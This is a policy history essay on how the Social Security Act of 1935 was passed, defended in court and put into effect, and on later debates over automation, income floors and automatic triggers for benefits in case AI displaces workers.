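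Executives also helped save old-age insurance, according to J. Douglas Brown, another of its drafters. He recalled that the cabinet members were still undecided in December 1934, when executives from Standard Oil of New Jersey, General Electric and Eastman Kodak strongly endorsed the plan. These companies had a financial interest in the plan. In February 1935 the consulting firm told its clients that a federal pension combined with a smaller company pension would probably cost them less than their existing schemes.

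Some of Domhoff's evidence is weaker. Stewart reported to the Social Science Research Council, a private research body, that plans he had helped to write had led to the creation of the Committee on Economic Security. Domhoff treats this as nearly conclusive evidence, but Stewart had been asking the council for money, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. It is also unclear how much experts with Rockefeller-funded jobs were following Rockefeller's wishes rather than their own judgment.

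The companies lost most of the argument over unemployment insurance. Stewart and the executives wanted strong national standards and contributions from workers, and the Act had neither. Domhoff blames Southern Democrats for the weak standards. He quotes a 1935 letter in which Latimer, who grew up in Mississippi, wrote that nearly all Southern members of Congress distrusted social laws that gave more power to Washington. Latimer thought they feared having to pay Black people benefits that would seem excessive by local standards.

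Perkins recalled that the Committee had chosen a national system and then reversed itself after its members talked to Congress. Eliot denied this and said that a state-by-state system had been certain from the start, although he admitted a "deep emotional stake" in the bill he had drafted. Either way, the companies did not get the unemployment system they wanted.

The Senate voted 51 to 35 to let firms with their own pension schemes opt out of old-age insurance. Roosevelt refused to accept this amendment, and the dispute delayed the Act by almost two months. An expert later questioned 17 executives who knew the details of the amendment, and 13 opposed it.

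Jill Quadagno argued more cautiously in 1984 that federal officials mediated between large companies, which could accept a national pension, and smaller firms and Southern planters, who wanted to keep cheap labour. Her account fits the mixed result better than one in which the large companies got their way.

The law probably passed because the Depression and the 1934 election made politicians want one, and because earlier work by officials and company experts let them produce one quickly. Witte thought the timing was lucky and doubted that Congress would have passed such a measure for many years if it had come up after 1935. He thought the Depression had made the law easier to pass in some ways but harder in others, because Congress was anxious not to burden business or increase the deficit. That is partly why the taxes started so low and the Treasury put nothing into the insurance funds.

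### Why the tax and the pension were in separate titles

Under the Tenth Amendment, powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government belong to the states or the people. The Constitution does not mention pensions or unemployment insurance, so the Act's drafters had to find another legal basis for them.

Grants to the states were fairly safe constitutionally. In 1923 the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to federal grants for the health of mothers and children, partly because states were free to refuse the money. The unemployment tax credit also had a precedent, in a federal estate tax that Florida had challenged without success. Eliot recounts that at Christmas 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis asked his son-in-law, Raushenbush, whether he had read the Florida case. This made Eliot confident that the Court would uphold the credit, but he could not say why in public.

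Old-age insurance was riskier because the federal government would run it alone. The drafters relied on Congress's power to tax and spend for the general welfare. They put the pension in Title II and the payroll tax in Title VIII, with the revenue going into the general Treasury. Government lawyers could then argue that Congress had passed an ordinary tax and a separate spending programme. "Nobody was being fooled by this", Eliot admitted, since the two titles used the same definitions. He only wanted to give a sympathetic justice a technical reason to uphold the law.

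DeWitt (1999) points out in *Constitutionality of Social Security Act* that the 1933 farm law had used the same arrangement, taxing food processors and paying farmers to produce less. The Supreme Court struck that law down in January 1936, five months after Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act. But in the same opinion, the Court accepted that Congress could spend money on public purposes that the Constitution does not list.

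### The Supreme Court's decisions of May 1937

In *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis*, an Alabama company sued to recover its first unemployment tax payment of $46.14. It argued, among other things, that the tax credit forced states to pass unemployment laws. On 24 May 1937 the Court rejected the claim by five votes to four. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the states remained free to refuse, and that tempting a state was not the same as coercing it.

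*Helvering v. Davis* concerned old-age insurance. George Davis owned shares in an electricity company and sued to stop it from paying the payroll tax. The Court ruled against him seven to two. Cardozo reasoned that Congress could spend money for the general welfare, and that poverty in old age was a national problem that the states could not solve separately. The Court found the pension lawful in its own right, so it did not need to decide whether the tax and the pension were really one scheme, and putting them in separate titles did not affect the result.

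Cardozo also likened people who lost their jobs because there was no work left to people too old to work. "Rescue becomes necessary irrespective of the cause", he wrote. On that reasoning, Congress could help workers displaced by machines without showing that machines were to blame.

DeWitt connects the rulings with Roosevelt's attempt to change the Court. In February 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more justices, and in March Justice Owen Roberts began to side with the liberals. The threat may have helped, but Roberts had already voted in the first of these cases at a private conference in December 1936. Roosevelt's landslide re-election that November may have mattered more.

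A federal benefit paid out of federal taxes would probably survive a legal challenge today, but a scheme that puts heavy pressure on the states would be less certain to. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of their existing Medicaid money to make them expand that programme. States might bring a similar challenge if Congress threatened to withdraw all their unemployment funding unless they raised benefits.

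### From the promise to the first payments

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 June 1934 | Roosevelt promises Congress a programme |
| 17 January 1935 | Supporters introduce the bill |
| 19 April 1935 | The House passes it |
| 19 June 1935 | The Senate passes its version |
| 14 August 1935 | Roosevelt signs the Act |
| February 1936 | Congress votes the money, and the first federal grants for Old-Age Assistance go out |
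| August 1936 | Wisconsin pays the first unemployment benefit |
| January 1937 | The payroll tax for old-age insurance begins |
| January 1938 | 22 states start to pay unemployment benefits |
| July 1939 | Every state is paying them |
| January 1940 | Monthly old-age pensions begin |

Even the quickest programme, Old-Age Assistance, took 20 months from the promise to the first grants. Part of the delay was accidental. Huey Long's filibuster at the end of the 1935 session kept the Senate from voting the money until February 1936. In the meantime, the new Social Security Board had to borrow staff from other agencies.

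Old-age insurance needed far more preparation. By May 1937 the Board had issued more than 26 million Social Security numbers and had about 150 local offices, before it knew whether the programme was lawful. The programme's first payments were small lump sums. Ernest Ackerman, a Cleveland streetcar motorman who retired a day after the programme began, received 17 cents. Ida May Fuller, a retired legal secretary in Vermont, got the first monthly cheque in January 1940, for $22.54.

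Many old people did not want to wait so long. The Saturday Evening Post's *Old People Still Want Their ‘Ham and Eggs’* (2023) describes calls in California for larger pensions that would start sooner. Robert Noble, a Los Angeles radio personality, promoted a state plan that seemed to need no unpopular tax.

Social Security Administration statistics show how long insurance remained the smaller programme for the old. These are approximate numbers for December of each year.

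| Year | People on Old-Age Assistance | Retired workers with an insurance pension | Everyone with monthly insurance benefits, including wives, widows and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 1.1 million | None | None |
| 1938 | 1.8 million | None | None |
| 1940 | 2.1 million | 112,000 | 222,000 |
| 1945 | 2.1 million | 518,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1950 | 2.8 million | 1.8 million | 3.5 million |

At the end of 1940, Old-Age Assistance supported more than 18 people for every retired worker on an insurance pension. It also paid more, averaging about $45 a month in late 1949, compared with about $26 for a retired worker's pension. In 1950 Congress raised insurance pensions by roughly three-quarters and extended them to more occupations. In early 1951, more than 15 years after the Act, the number of old people with insurance benefits passed the number on assistance.

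### People who were already out of work

As the Committee had warned, unemployment insurance did nothing for people who had been out of work since before it began. It did help many people who lost their jobs in the recession of 1937–38, just as most of the first states were starting to pay benefits. But states paid only about $400 million in 1938, when some 10 million people were unemployed. The Works Progress Administration paid its workers about $1.75 billion that year, more than four times as much.

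The long-term unemployed therefore depended on public jobs, or on state or county relief if they could not get such a job. Contributory insurance could not have paid benefits much sooner, since it needs time to build up funds and work records. A government can shorten the delay by borrowing to pay the first claims, but the Congress of 1935 was trying to keep the deficit down.

### Automation without mass unemployment

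In the 1950s, Americans again worried that machines would displace workers, even though unemployment was low. Congress held its first hearings on automation in 1955, when unemployment averaged 4.4 percent, slightly above the rate of November 2026.

The resulting report, the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), accepted that some people would suffer. It presented a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers as its most disturbing finding. It also pointed to middle-aged workers whose skills could suddenly become obsolete, and to towns such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, where diesel locomotives had helped to cause lasting unemployment. It called for employers to count the cost of retraining displaced workers against the savings from automation. But it concluded that no broad new economic law was necessary, because the Employment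 Act of 1946 already committed the government to high employment and displaced workers would be able to find other jobs in a prosperous economy.

According to the report, its assessment would have to change greatly if automation proved to be reducing the job chances of people entering the labour force. Researchers are now investigating whether AI is having this effect on young workers.

Unemployment then rose to almost 7 percent in the recessions of 1958 and 1961, and the warnings became more dramatic. In March 1964 a group of writers, economists and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, which was breaking the link between jobs and income.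 They asked the government to guarantee every person and family an adequate income as a right. In the meantime they wanted large programmes of public works, housing and education.

The forecast was wrong, at least for the following decades. A large tax cut in 1964 increased spending, and unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent in two years and to 3.5 percent by 1969. The tax cut and the Vietnam War may have hidden some displacement, but machines had not reduced the total need for workers by much.

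### The income floor of 1966

In August 1964, Congress responded to the fear of automation by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, with members from business, unions and universities. Its members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's report, recommended managing total spending so that most people could find ordinary jobs.

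The commission proposed a five-year programme of public jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and similar places for people employers still would not hire. It would start with 500,000 jobs at a cost of about $2 billion, or $4,000 each, and could grow every year. The commission estimated that public services could use 5.3 million people with fairly low skills. It suggested tying the programme to unemployment in particular regions or groups, so that it could expand where people needed it and shrink elsewhere.

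The commission also asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance, or negative income tax, which pays money to families whose income falls below a set level. Under the welfare rules of the time, a family usually lost a dollar of aid for every dollar it earned. A negative income tax would reduce aid by only part of each dollar earned, so working would still raise a family's income. The commission estimated that different versions would cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

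The commission justified the income floor by arguing that rising productivity had made a decent minimum affordable, and that many poor people were too old, ill or busy with children to benefit from a strong job market. This was a better argument than the one in *The Triple Revolution* because it did not depend on a forecast about technology. But it also made the proposal an anti-poverty measure that offered less to a displaced machinist who had savings or a working wife.

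### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

President Richard Nixon proposed an income floor for families with children in August 1969. Under his Family Assistance Plan, a family of four with no income would get $1,600 a year, about 43 percent of the official poverty line. It could earn $720 without losing anything, and would then lose 50 cents for each further dollar:

payment = $1,600 − ½ × (earnings − $720)

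A family that earned $2,000 would get $960, for a total of $2,960. Payments would stop once earnings reached $3,920. Working parents could qualify, which made the plan much broader than existing welfare. Adults able to work, except mothers of young children, would have to accept a job or training.

The House passed the plan 243 to 155 in April 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it that November. Conservatives thought it would be expensive and discourage work. They also showed that some families could lose more in food, housing and medical help than they gained in extra earnings. Liberals thought $1,600 was far too little, and the National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, demanded $5,500. Some Southern politicians feared that the payments would make it harder to fill low-paid jobs. The House passed a revised version in 1971, but it failed in the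 Senate the following year.

In 1972 Congress created a national income floor, Supplemental Security Income, for poor people who were old, blind or disabled. It replaced Old-Age Assistance in most of the country from 1974. Congress did not expect these people to work, and it refused to guarantee a minimum income to families with parents who could.

### Whether a new law needs mass unemployment

Congress has often expanded income support when most people had jobs. It added disability insurance in 1956 and health insurance for the old in 1965. Yellin, in *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, describes how Congress repeatedly raised pensions and widened their coverage in the 1950s, while ordinary Americans sent huge numbers of letters. Congress therefore doesn't need a crisis to expand an existing programme whose users are numerous and popular.

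New support for unemployed adults who can work has been harder to win without a crisis. The main American examples are the Act of 1935, which followed years of depression, and the temporary benefits of 2020, which followed a sudden collapse in employment. Two cases are too few for a firm rule, and Nixon's plan came close enough to passing without a crisis that a different Senate committee might have changed the result.

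A crisis doesn't guarantee a lasting law either. The benefits of 2020 came quickly but were temporary. Slow displacement by AI may never force Congress to act, and sudden displacement would probably lead it to spend heavily before it had time to design anything permanent.

### Building in advance with automatic triggers

The case for waiting is that nobody knows yet whom AI will displace or for how long. A government that had believed *The Triple Revolution* in 1964 might have created an enormous programme for a problem that did not appear. But offices, records and rules take a long time to set up, as they did between 1935 and 1940, which is a reason to start early.

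An automatic trigger avoids much of this choice. Congress passes the law now, but extra benefits or public jobs start only when a published statistic crosses a set threshold. Officials can build and test the payment system beforehand, so the main cost in good years is administrative.

The choice of statistic affects how soon payments start. The national unemployment rate has reached 8.5 percent, the trigger in Senator Wyden's bill, in only four downturns since the Second World War. In the recession that began in December 2007, the rate did not reach that level until March 2009, when employers had already cut more than five million jobs. A lower threshold, or one based on how fast unemployment is rising, would have started payments sooner. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed sending payments when the three-month average rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of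 the past year. Her rule would have started payments in the first half of 2008.

Sahm's rule works well for sudden recessions but could miss slow displacement. If unemployment rose from 4 percent by 0.4 points a year, it would reach 8 percent after ten years without setting off either trigger. Neither would count people who had stopped looking for work. A government could add a third trigger based on the share of people aged 20 to 54 who have jobs, compared with a fixed year such as 2026. This would pick up graduates who never find a first job. The share would also fall if more young people chose to study for longer, so the trigger would need adjusting for changes in college enrolment.

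The benefits should also end automatically when the same statistic recovers, rather than on a date that Congress has to keep extending. This makes the support harder to block. In 1970, opponents of Nixon's plan needed only to stop a bill in one committee. To stop payments that were already law, opponents would have to win votes in both houses and usually get the president's signature.

Congress could still repeal a trigger, and a badly chosen one could lead to payments to people who did not need help. But if the forecast was wrong, a programme with a trigger would cost much less than one that started at once. If Congress had promised in 1964 to guarantee incomes once unemployment reached 8 percent, it would have paid nothing until January 1975, when a recession, rather than automation, had put millions of people out of work.
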